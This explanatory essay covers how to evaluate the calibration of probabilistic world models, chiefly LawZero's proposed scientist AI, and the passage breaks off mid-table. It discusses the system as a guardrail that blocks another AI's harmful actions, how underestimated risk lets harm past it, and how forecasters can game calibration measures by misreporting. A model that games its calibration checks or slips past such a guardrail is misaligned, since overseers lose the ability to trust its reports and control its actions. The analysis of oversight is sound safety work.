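# Evaluating the calibration and trustworthiness of probabilistic world models

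## What a scientist AI's probabilities are supposed to be

A probabilistic world model takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Weather models do this for rain, epidemic models for case counts, and language models can do it for almost any question. Evaluating such a system means finding out when people can rely on its probabilities. This depends partly on calibration, which means that about 30% of the events the system puts at 30% should happen. But calibration is a property of many answers together, and nobody can check it until the outcomes are known. People will also want to ask a general world model about unprecedented disasters, other people's intentions, and the results of actions that nobody ends up taking.

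The scientist AI is a proposed world model with that very wide scope. It would estimate the probability that statements are true, and it would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, are designing it as an alternative to AI agents, which choose actions to reach goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which the system assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

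One day's weather cannot show whether 0.05 was a good probability for rain in Montreal. Rain would not refute it, since things with a 5% chance do happen, and a dry day would be unsurprising under 0.01 or 0.3 as well. Judging the number requires a standard for what it should have been. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from a chosen prior and a fixed body of data, though that probability can still be wrong about Montreal's weather.

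### From text to a probability

Most text records what people chose to write, which is often false, so the design starts with a step called contextualization, which sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed code enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, with its source, venue and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 2025 Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record as a fact that the society made this claim. Whether the claim is true would be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity whose probability the system has to infer from the rest of the data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, that if flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, the system would learn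 more about the people who write them without necessarily assigning their view a higher probability. Contextualization is so far a list of requirements, and nobody has published a finished algorithm for it.

Next comes the prior, P_0, which is a set of probabilities fixed before any data arrive. It covers candidate causal models, each of which is in effect a program for how some things in the world depend on other things and on chance. Every candidate gets a probability above zero, and shorter programs might get more. Conditioning the prior on the dataset D_n, with its n records, yields the target posterior P_n:

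P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question and x is any context the user supplies. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two candidate models of New Year's Day in Montreal. Under the "dry" model it rains in 5% of years, and under the "wet" model in 20%. The prior gives each model a probability of one half, and the data are ten New Year's Days without rain. The probability of those data is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.60, under the dry model and 0.80 to the tenth power, about 0.11, under the wet model. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the corresponding figure and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the dry model about 85% and the wet model about 15%. The posterior probability of rain is the weighted average, 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20, or roughly 0.073.

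This calculation is easy to do by hand with two candidates, but it is intractable with all the causal models that one can write in natural language, mathematics and code. Since P_n can't be computed exactly, the design includes a neural network, the Predictor, or Q, which learns to approximate it. The Predictor can return a probability directly or average over several sets of intermediate statements that a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes as relevant. For a mathematical conjecture, these statements might form a sketch of a proof, and for the rain query they might concern winter temperatures or storm tracks. The Explainer only suggests which statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write Q for the final answer, whether it is direct or averaged.

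The last object is the true distribution, P*, the unknown process that generates events in the world and governs which of them end up in the dataset.

### Two errors that outcomes measure together

An answer from Q can go wrong in two places. Computation error is the difference between Q and P_n, and it arises because training and computing time are finite. Model error covers the ways in which P_n itself misleads, through its hypotheses, its prior or its data. On a single query it shows up as the difference between P_n and P*, so the total error is a sum:

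Q − P* = (Q − P_n) + (P_n − P*)

In the toy example, suppose Q returns 0.05, P_n is 0.073, and the true chance of rain is 0.12 because winters have warmed, which neither candidate model allows for. Q is then 0.07 too low, of which about 0.023 is computation error and 0.047 is model error.

No record of outcomes can recover this split. Score a forecast by its squared error, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected score of an answer Q is

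P*(1 − P*) + (Q − P*)²

The first term is chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the square of the total error. Neither term contains P_n, so even by scoring a million answers this way, we can learn only how far Q is from the world, not the reason for the difference.

The two errors can cancel. If sloppy training led Q to return 0.12, its answer would match the true chance, and its expected score would be 0.106, compared with 0.108 for the exact posterior (lower is better). But its computation error would have doubled, from 0.023 to 0.047. A good record on rain could therefore be the result of a coincidence that we would have little reason to expect on questions about, say, toxicology.

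The split matters in practice because the remedies differ. More computing only brings Q closer to P_n, because training aims at the posterior for a fixed dataset. Reducing model error requires more informative data, a better prior or a wider set of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues assume that a correct model is among the candidates, but even then a finite dataset can leave P_n far from the truth. They are explicit that an "honest" Predictor can be mistaken, since by "honest" they mean that it reports its best approximation of P_n without regard to what the report will cause.

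### The accuracy targets

For Bengio and colleagues, a Predictor is accurate if it approaches P_n, avoids unwarranted confidence and interprets statements as the questioner meant them.

They often treat Q as a confidence classifier with two thresholds, so that an answer close enough to 1 counts as "true", one close enough to 0 counts as "false", and anything between counts as "unknown". For statements whose truth follows from the data, they argue that Q's error rate as a classifier approaches that of a posterior with unlimited data. They acknowledge that the truth of most interesting statements does not follow from the data. For example, no dataset available today implies whether it will rain in 2030.

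They handle such cases by making claims about the probability instead of the event. "It will rain" is uncertain, but "P_n gives rain a probability below 0.10" is a mathematical claim whose truth is fixed by the prior and the data. The same is true of the probability P_n gives to a claim about something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. It is hard to establish that Q is within 0.02 of P_n, but if someone knew that it was, any Q below 0.08 would guarantee a P_n below 0.10, and a user could act on that threshold without knowing P_n exactly.

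Unwarranted confidence has its own definition, epistemic caution. Fix a number ρ between 0 and 1. A query counts as a failure if Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while P_n is below 1 − ρ, or, in the mirror case, if Q is below ρ/2 while P_n is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a failure means that Q is above 0.95 while P_n is below 0.90, or that Q is below 0.05 while P_n is above 0.10. Some invented pairs show where the line falls:

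| Q | P_n | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No: P_n is not below 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 0.40 | No: Q is not above 0.95 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | No: P_n is not above 0.10 |

The pair 0.94 and 0.40 is a very poor answer, but it passes because Q is just outside the confident zone. It would fail at ρ = 0.2. In the bottom row, Q understates the posterior by a factor of 500 and still passes. Catching that error takes a much smaller ρ, such as 0.01, which matters a lot if the statement is about a rare and serious harm. Bengio and colleagues address this by asking for caution at every ρ as training continues. A developer who tests a finished system at only one value of ρ will not get that protection.

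A Predictor could be cautious just by returning 0.5 for everything. It would never fail at any ρ, but it would be useless, so the definition of accuracy also requires Q to approach P_n.

The remaining target is semantic coverage, which a Predictor has if it does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it. For example, "rain in Montreal" might or might not include freezing drizzle at the airport. If the wording leaves this open, the probability should reflect both readings. The argument that Q will manage this is informal. It rests on the language skills of existing models and on the idea that a misread statement would fit badly with related evidence. Bengio and colleagues propose language tests to check it.

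### What remains unproved

Bengio and colleagues' proof of epistemic caution starts from the fact that Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2 on any failing query, which is 0.05 when ρ is 0.1. They assume that the share of deployment queries with a gap that large shrinks to zero as training continues, so the share of failures must shrink to zero too. The proof is valid, but it assumes nearly all of what it concludes. Their requirement that the training objective have P_n as its only minimum is weaker than this assumption, because a real network trained for a finite time can stop far from that minimum.

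The result is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as computing grows without limit. It includes no rate, so a developer can't use it to work out how much training would bring the failure share below 1%. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this remaining error and empirically validating epistemic caution to future work.

The guarantee also applies only to the average failure rate over the queries that users actually send. A failure rate of one in a thousand would still allow a thousand confident errors in a million queries, and the accuracy result does not prevent those errors from clustering on one unusual and dangerous topic. The safety part of the design requires training to give some minimum weight to queries about harm, which should help but does not guarantee the answer to any single query. The average also changes if users start asking different things.

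The limit that seems hardest to remove through engineering is that all of this concerns P_n. Even if every assumption held and Q matched P_n perfectly, the probabilities would reflect only what the prior and the data support. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle the separate question of whether a finite dataset holds enough information for the posterior to recognise a given hazard.

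### Why the guardrail raises the stakes

LawZero plans to use the scientist AI in high-stakes decisions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, it will first serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The scientist AI would apply the same check to its own answers. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and Q estimates a 55% chance of success. Before releasing that figure, the software around Q gets two probabilities for the same harmful event, one if the user sees the figure and one if the user gets no answer. The first is 30%, so the system withholds the figure and returns "noprediction". In the formal version, Bengio and colleagues compare the two probabilities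 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the risk without an answer were 1%, for example, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

Both probabilities in this comparison come from Q, so the scheme depends on their accuracy. The system refuses harmless requests when Q overestimates the risk of harm, and allows harmful actions, perhaps without human review, when Q underestimates it. Bengio and colleagues sensibly recommend conservative thresholds with a margin for approximation error, but that margin covers only Q's error in approximating P_n. If no hypothesis with substantial weight in P_n includes the way a new compound causes harm, even a perfect copy of P_n would let the request through. Their main safety theorem has the same limit, because they define a dangerous Predictor by the harm that P_n expects from it. They also assume, without proof, that many releases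 that each pass the check will not add up to an unacceptable risk.

### No published test of a trained Predictor

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three works, none of which evaluates a trained Predictor. The only experiment among them tests whether existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances to their internal activations. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but give no results.

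LawZero's announcements are consistent with this. In July 2026, it said that computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia would support training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) said would pay for the next phase of its technical plan. Be Giant reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero may have unreleased internal results.

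The full design calls for training Q from scratch, but researchers could get partial evidence sooner. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the scientist AI's objective and data, then comparing it with the original. For now, the evidence comes from other forecasting systems, such as weather models and language models that answer questions about future events. These systems differ from Q in their training and data, so their results are better evidence of which checks work than of how well Q would do on them.

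## Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Once the outcomes of a set of questions are known, an evaluator usually judges the forecaster with a scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the log score. Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. It ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over the questions. Giving a probability of 0.9 to something that happens scores 0.105, while giving it 0.01 scores 4.6.

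The Brier score and the log score are both proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that a statement has probability p but reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. The expected log penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero also gives q = p. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, and so would do better by exaggerating. A proper score removes that incentive, but it doesn't ensure that the forecaster's belief is accurate.

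### Three forecasters and 100 questions

Suppose three forecasters judge the same 100 statements, half of which are true. Forecaster A always says 0.5. Forecaster B says 0.9 for 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 are true. Forecaster C divides the statements into the same two groups as B but says 0.99 and 0.01.

To see where their scores come from, group the statements by the probability that the forecaster gave them. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the fraction of the group that was true, so despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's fraction and the overall fraction, here 0.5. It measures how well the forecaster separated true statements from false ones. Uncertainty is the overall fraction times one minus itself, which is 0.25 for all three forecasters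 because they faced the same questions. The Brier score is then

reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's probabilities carry information about the individual statements. C's probabilities are as informative as B's, but C scores worse because it is overconfident. It loses about 5% of B's advantage over A on the Brier score and about 39% on the log score. If C had assigned probabilities of 1 and 0, its Brier score would have been 0.10 and its log score infinite. This difference matters for a guardrail, which may allow an action because the estimated risk is 0.01 when the true risk is 0.10. Rare events make it even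 harder to choose a score.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that every proper score splits into a calibration part (the reliability term) and a remainder called refinement. For the Brier score, refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it is 0.25 for A and 0.09 for both B and C. It is also the best score achievable by relabelling, which means replacing each distinct forecast number with a better one. A user who noticed that C's 0.99s came true 90% of the time could read them as 0.9 and recover B's score. Foster and Hart analyse a running version of relabelling, in which each new forecast is the fraction of earlier events in the same group that happened. Relabelling cannot improve the score of A, who gave every statement the same number.

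The split also shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still have a large total error, Q − P*. If the true chances were 0.9 and 0.1, A was wrong by 0.4 on every statement, even though A's reliability term was zero. A's average squared error is 0.16, which equals the resolution that A lacks.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. C's extra sharpness makes it worse than B, so sharpness can't be a goal on its own. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. By that principle, B is better than A because both are calibrated and B is sharper, and C is ruled out because it isn't calibrated.

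"Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness" illustrates the need for both properties with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome from a distribution centred on that number. The "ideal" forecaster knew the state and the correct spread of outcomes around it. The "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The "unfocused" forecaster knew the state but blended in a second distribution, shifted up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster assigned each forecast to one of three biased students.

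| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average interval width | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

All four forecasters had almost perfect interval coverage and passed the standard calibration check of the time, which is based on where the outcomes fall within the forecast distributions. Judging by calibration alone, an evaluator would have had no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster to one who ignored the weather. Interval width and the log score both ranked the ideal forecaster first.

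The principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration depends on how demanding the calibration check is. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that it leads to the ideal forecaster, but they also constructed forecasts that met one calibration condition while being sharper than the true distribution. With a weak check, choosing the sharpest forecaster can therefore favor an overconfident one. A proper score is safer for the final ranking because no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

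### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots each stated probability against the fraction of those events that happened. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, as both of B's points do. C's points lie off it, because events it gave a probability of 0.99 happened 90% of the time and events it gave 0.01 happened 10% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of forecasts. It is 0 for A and B and 0.09 for C.

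Calibration is easy to check when forecasters use only two probabilities. But a neural network may output 0.8312 only once, so evaluators group forecasts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the fraction of events that happened. Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a system assigns 0.82 to statements that are true 92% of the time and, equally often, 0.88 to statements that are true 78% of the time. The average forecast and the fraction of true statements are both 0.85, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated even though every forecast in it is off by 0.10.

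Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. For any choice of bins, they can construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The problem also turned up in a real image classifier. They adjusted its confidence on 20,000 photographs and measured its calibration on 25,000 others. With 15 bins, a common choice, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They averaged squared gaps and took the root, but ECE gave similar findings.)

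Finer bins each contain fewer outcomes, so their observed frequencies are noisier. In a bin of ten events that each have a 50% chance, the observed frequency will differ from a perfect forecast by about 0.12 on average, by luck alone. Narrowing the bins can therefore show error that isn't there, as well as reveal real error that wide bins hide. Kumar and colleagues show that the usual estimator requires a number of outcomes proportional to the number of bins. A corrected estimator from meteorology requires a number proportional only to the square root of the number of bins, so using 100 times as many bins takes about 10 times as much data.

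ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts barely change. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 statements, and half of them are true, the ECE is 0. If the forecasts then move by just 0.001, to 0.501 for the true statements and 0.499 for the false ones, the ECE without bins becomes 0.499, because every statement at 0.501 is true and every statement at 0.499 is false. Binning does not prevent this, since a small change can still move a forecast across the edge of a bin.

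Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed a steadier measure called the distance from calibration. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the average amount by which the forecasts differ from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001 after the change, which is consistent with how little the forecasts moved.

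### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Unlike the Brier score, ECE isn't proper. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and reports each probability exactly will almost never report the same number twice, so the observed frequency for almost every number is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero.

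Binning would shrink that gap, but Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known before theirs, including the distance from calibration, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. Developers who choose between models by ECE could therefore favour the vaguer one.

Haghtalab and colleagues had already found the same weakness where outcomes arrive one at a time. In their example, days come in blocks of three: the first has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over many blocks, chance will make the fraction of first days with rain differ slightly from one half, so the honest forecaster gets a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster can remove this error. If the first day is wet, they also say 0.5 for the second, which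 they know will be dry. If the first day is dry, they also say 0.5 for the third, which they know will be wet. Every block then has exactly one wet and one dry day forecast at 0.5, so the calibration is perfect. But the strategic forecaster's Brier score is worse, at 0.167 compared with 0.083 for the honest forecaster.

To fix this, Haghtalab and colleagues propose measuring calibration on a random subset of the days. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so it gains little by cancelling them, and honest forecasts come within a constant factor of the best achievable error. Qiao and Zhao, in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), found that measures based on the losses from bad decisions also reward misreporting. Under those measures, the forecaster gains by hedging against future uncertainty instead of cancelling past errors.

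For questions answered all at once, Hartline and colleagues designed a measure under which no report has a lower expected error than the honest one. It draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, splits the forecasts there, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, and squares the two totals. The score is the sum of these squares divided by the square of the number of questions, averaged over thresholds. In the 100-question example, A and B score 0 and C scores about 0.004. Because the measure still doesn't distinguish A from B, an evaluator would also want a proper score.

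### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

The Predictor is supposed to approximate Bayesian reasoning. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated, though not that it will be. The forecaster starts with a fixed prior, gives a probability of rain for the next day, sees the outcome, updates, and repeats. Someone then picks out a set of days by any rule that doesn't use the outcome of the day in question, such as all days with a forecast near 30%. If the set grows without limit, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast and the fraction of rainy days will converge. This is because, given everything the forecaster knows beforehand, each day's outcome minus its forecast has an expected value of zero, so the errors average out.

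But this certainty is the forecaster's own. Suppose that for years 80% of daily temperatures were above the forecaster's stated medians. A forecaster who kept strictly to their original prior would have to call this bad luck and go on expecting good calibration. Dawid found this result uncomfortable for the theory of rational belief, but harmless for a constructed statistical system, since people use such a system tentatively and change or discard it when it fails. A scientist AI's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is well calibrated.

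Dawid also showed that if the true process is among the candidate models, then under fairly mild conditions the posterior converges to it and the forecasts actually become calibrated. Without that assumption, calibration is not guaranteed. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that for every prior there is a possible world in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. For example, the true chance of rain could depend on the forecast and never match it, such as being 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3.

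A well-calibrated model can still be wrong. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who treats days as independent and predicts rain from little more than its past frequency. Suppose rain follows rain 80% of the time and follows a dry day 20% of the time, so half of all days are wet. The forecasts settle near 0.5 and look calibrated overall, but on days after rain it rains 80% of the time. Dawid's theorem allows an evaluator to check calibration on just those days, and subgroup calibration takes this idea much further.

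All of this assumes that the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A Predictor trained on a fixed dataset may have to answer thousands of questions without that feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, forecasters should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. In the Montreal example, the exact posterior gave rain on New Year's Day a probability of 0.073, averaging a dry model at 5% and a wet model at 20%. If it were used to forecast a thousand future New Year's Days at once, it would give 0.073 for each, which implies about 73 rainy days. The actual total would be near 50 if the dry model were right and near 200 if the wet model were. The posterior would look miscalibrated even though it was computed correctly. Evaluators should therefore be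 wary of counting a thousand questions that share one unknown as a thousand separate tests.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Forecaster A needed to know only that half the statements were true. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. The paper treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. The opponent can defeat any forecaster who doesn't randomize, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5 and keeping the day dry otherwise. If the forecaster may randomize, there is a method that brings the stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

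*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. Suppose Nature had to announce in advance the probabilities with which it would choose each sequence. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest whole percent, which over a long enough run would keep the expected reliability term at or below 0.01. In a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain and both may randomize, the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can secure the same result without the announcement. So a single randomized strategy, using no meteorology, can keep the expected reliability term at or below 0.01 for every sequence, including real weather.

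Adding more calibration checks does not remove the problem. An evaluator could test the forecasts separately on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and on every other subset that a computer program could pick out from past outcomes. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster without knowledge can eventually pass all of these checks. Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of outcomes and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost always pass. An ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that is just as likely to pass such a test.

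Proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster against an unknown process, as Foster and Vohra note in their survey. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who predicts each day correctly with certainty. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0 (Foster and Hart, 2023), which shows that the second forecaster knows more. On real questions, however, nobody knows the lowest achievable score. B's 0.09 would be the best possible if the remaining errors were pure chance, but mediocre if the available data were enough to determine most of the answers.

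These theorems don't make it likely that a trained Predictor would game a calibration test. The general strategy needs feedback after each forecast, and some tests would be very hard to game in practice. Foster and Vohra describe one, by Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently. A Predictor that has to commit to all its answers before any outcome arrives can't adjust later forecasts to offset earlier errors, though it can still stay close to the base rate. Forecasters with very different amounts of knowledge can all be well calibrated. Poor calibration on many independent questions is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than good calibration is evidence that the system understands the subject.

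Comparison is therefore the more useful test. An evaluator can score the Predictor against the base rate, a simple statistical model and other forecasters on the same questions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed, according to Foster and Vohra, that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify which one within a fixed time and to any desired precision. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither knows them, both can still produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify the one who does.

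## Calibration within subgroups and for decisions

Dawid's rain forecaster, who gave a probability of about 0.5 every day, looked calibrated over all days but not over the days after rain. A world model that answers questions in many fields can fail in the same way. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to each of 1,000 statements about chemistry, of which 200 are true, and 1,000 statements about history, of which 800 are true. Half of the 2,000 statements are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probabilities are 0.3 too high in chemistry and 0.3 too low in history.

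This can happen even if the model's answers vary. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. If, say, its answers at 0.7 confidence are right 90% of the time for capitals and 50% of the time for citations, in equal numbers, it is perfectly calibrated at 0.7 but badly overconfident for a user who only wants citations. In a guardrail, overestimates of risk in cookery could cancel out underestimates in toxicology when calibration is measured overall.

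### Correcting one group at a time

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect groups of people, such as loan applicants, from poorly calibrated predictions. For a world model, the groups could be chemistry questions, questions about the future and questions that contain a negation, and one question could belong to all three.

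The definition has a tolerance, α. Within each group, the members that received the same predicted probability must have an average true probability within α of that prediction. A share α of each group is exempt, because some probability levels have too few members to check. The groups must also be identifiable before the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a city where the forecast is an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor might complain that the forecast was unfair to the two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

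Their algorithm starts by giving every question a probability of 0.5, though a developer can also start from an existing model's predictions. It then looks for a combination of group and probability level where the average prediction is too far from the observed frequency, ignoring very small combinations. When it finds one, it shifts every prediction in that combination by the difference. In the example above, it would subtract 0.3 from the chemistry predictions and add 0.3 to the history ones. When groups overlap, correcting one combination can make another inaccurate, so the algorithm repeats the search until none needs correcting. A developer can save the corrections and apply them in the same order to new questions, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

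The process must stop because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a combination contains a share s of all questions and has an average bias of d, shifting its predictions by d to remove the bias lowers the mean squared distance from the truth by s × d². That distance is at most 0.25 when every prediction starts at 0.5, and it can't fall below zero. If each correction covers at least 1% of the questions and shifts their predictions by at least 0.05, it lowers the distance by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. The published bound is looser because it allows for errors in the estimated frequencies. Because corrections bring predictions closer to the truth, making an existing model multicalibrated barely increases its squared error, if at all, and often reduces it.

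The cost in data is higher. To estimate a frequency near 0.5 to within about 0.05, an evaluator needs roughly 400 outcomes. If the combination in question contains 1% of all questions, that means collecting about 40,000 outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sample roughly proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

is enough, where γ is the share of questions in the smallest group. Halving the tolerance multiplies this figure by about 45, and halving the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. Part of the cost comes from using the same sample repeatedly. Each correction determines which combinations the algorithm checks next, so it can end up fitting accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy, which add noise so that no single record has much influence.

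Computing time is a separate problem, because the general algorithm has to go through the groups one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, in the general case, a faster search would also solve a learning theory problem that researchers believe is very hard.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) recasts this kind of check as a test of whether simulated outcomes can be told apart from real ones. A program called a distinguisher receives a case with either its real outcome or one simulated from the predictor's probability, and accepts or rejects the pair. The predictor passes if every distinguisher in a stated collection accepts real and simulated outcomes at nearly the same rate.

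The model that assigns 0.5 to every statement fails against a very simple distinguisher, which accepts whenever the statement is about chemistry and the outcome is "true". Half the statements are about chemistry and 20% of those are true, so the distinguisher accepts 10% of the real pairs. It accepts 25% of the simulated pairs, because the simulation makes half of the chemistry statements true.

Dwork and colleagues describe four versions of the game, using a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival.

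| Level | What the board can use |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files and outcomes |
| Sample access | The same, plus the program's prediction for each patient |
| Oracle access | The same, plus predictions for any other patients the board asks about |
| Code access | The program's full code |

Passing at the first level requires the right average in every group, and passing at the second is essentially multicalibration. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but the program assigns 1 to a random half of them and 0 to the rest. The averages are right, so a board that sees only files and outcomes would notice nothing wrong. A board that also sees the predictions can detect the problem, because simulated outcomes always match the predictions and real ones match only half the time.

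Oracle access makes the tests much more powerful, partly because the board can check the program's answers to harder problems against its answers to easier ones. Dwork and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem, that in some possible worlds no predictor of modest size can pass at this level, even against fast distinguishers. They conclude that auditors should be able to query an algorithm instead of receiving only its past predictions. The same argument applies to the Predictor, since an evaluator who had only its old answers would be limited to the weaker tests.

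Passing these tests still doesn't show that the probabilities are close to the true ones. Suppose half of all cases are certain to turn out "true" and the other half "false", but no feasible computation can distinguish them. A predictor that says 0.5 for every case would pass every feasible test, even though its total error, Q − P*, would be 0.5 in size on each one. Dwork and colleagues accept this as a limit on what anyone can learn from observed outcomes. For a user with the same limited computing power, 0.5 may also be the most useful answer available.

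### Calibration for an allow-or-block decision

Someone who uses probabilities to choose between a few actions may not need them to be calibrated at every level. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts from a list of loss functions, each of which gives the loss from every action under every outcome. Each loss function has a decision rule, which is to take the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. The forecasts are decision calibrated for the list if, for every combination of a loss function and a decision rule from the list, the average loss implied by the forecasts equals the actual average loss.

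Users can therefore estimate their losses before any outcomes arrive. They also can't do better by switching to another rule on the list, because their own rule has the lowest predicted loss and the predictions are right for all the rules.

For example, suppose a guardrail's operator counts each blocked action as a loss of 1 and each harmful action that gets through as a loss of 20. Allowing an action with a probability of harm p has an expected loss of 20p, so the operator should block whenever p is above 0.05. Out of 10,000 actions, the Predictor gives 9,000 a risk of 0.02 and 1,000 a risk of 0.30. The guardrail allows the 9,000 and blocks the rest, and the operator expects 180 harmful actions and a total loss of 4,600. The actual loss depends on how many of the allowed actions turn out to be harmful:

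| Harmful actions among those allowed | Actual loss | Loss if the guardrail had blocked everything |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 360 | 8,200 | 10,000 |
| 720 | 15,400 | 10,000 |

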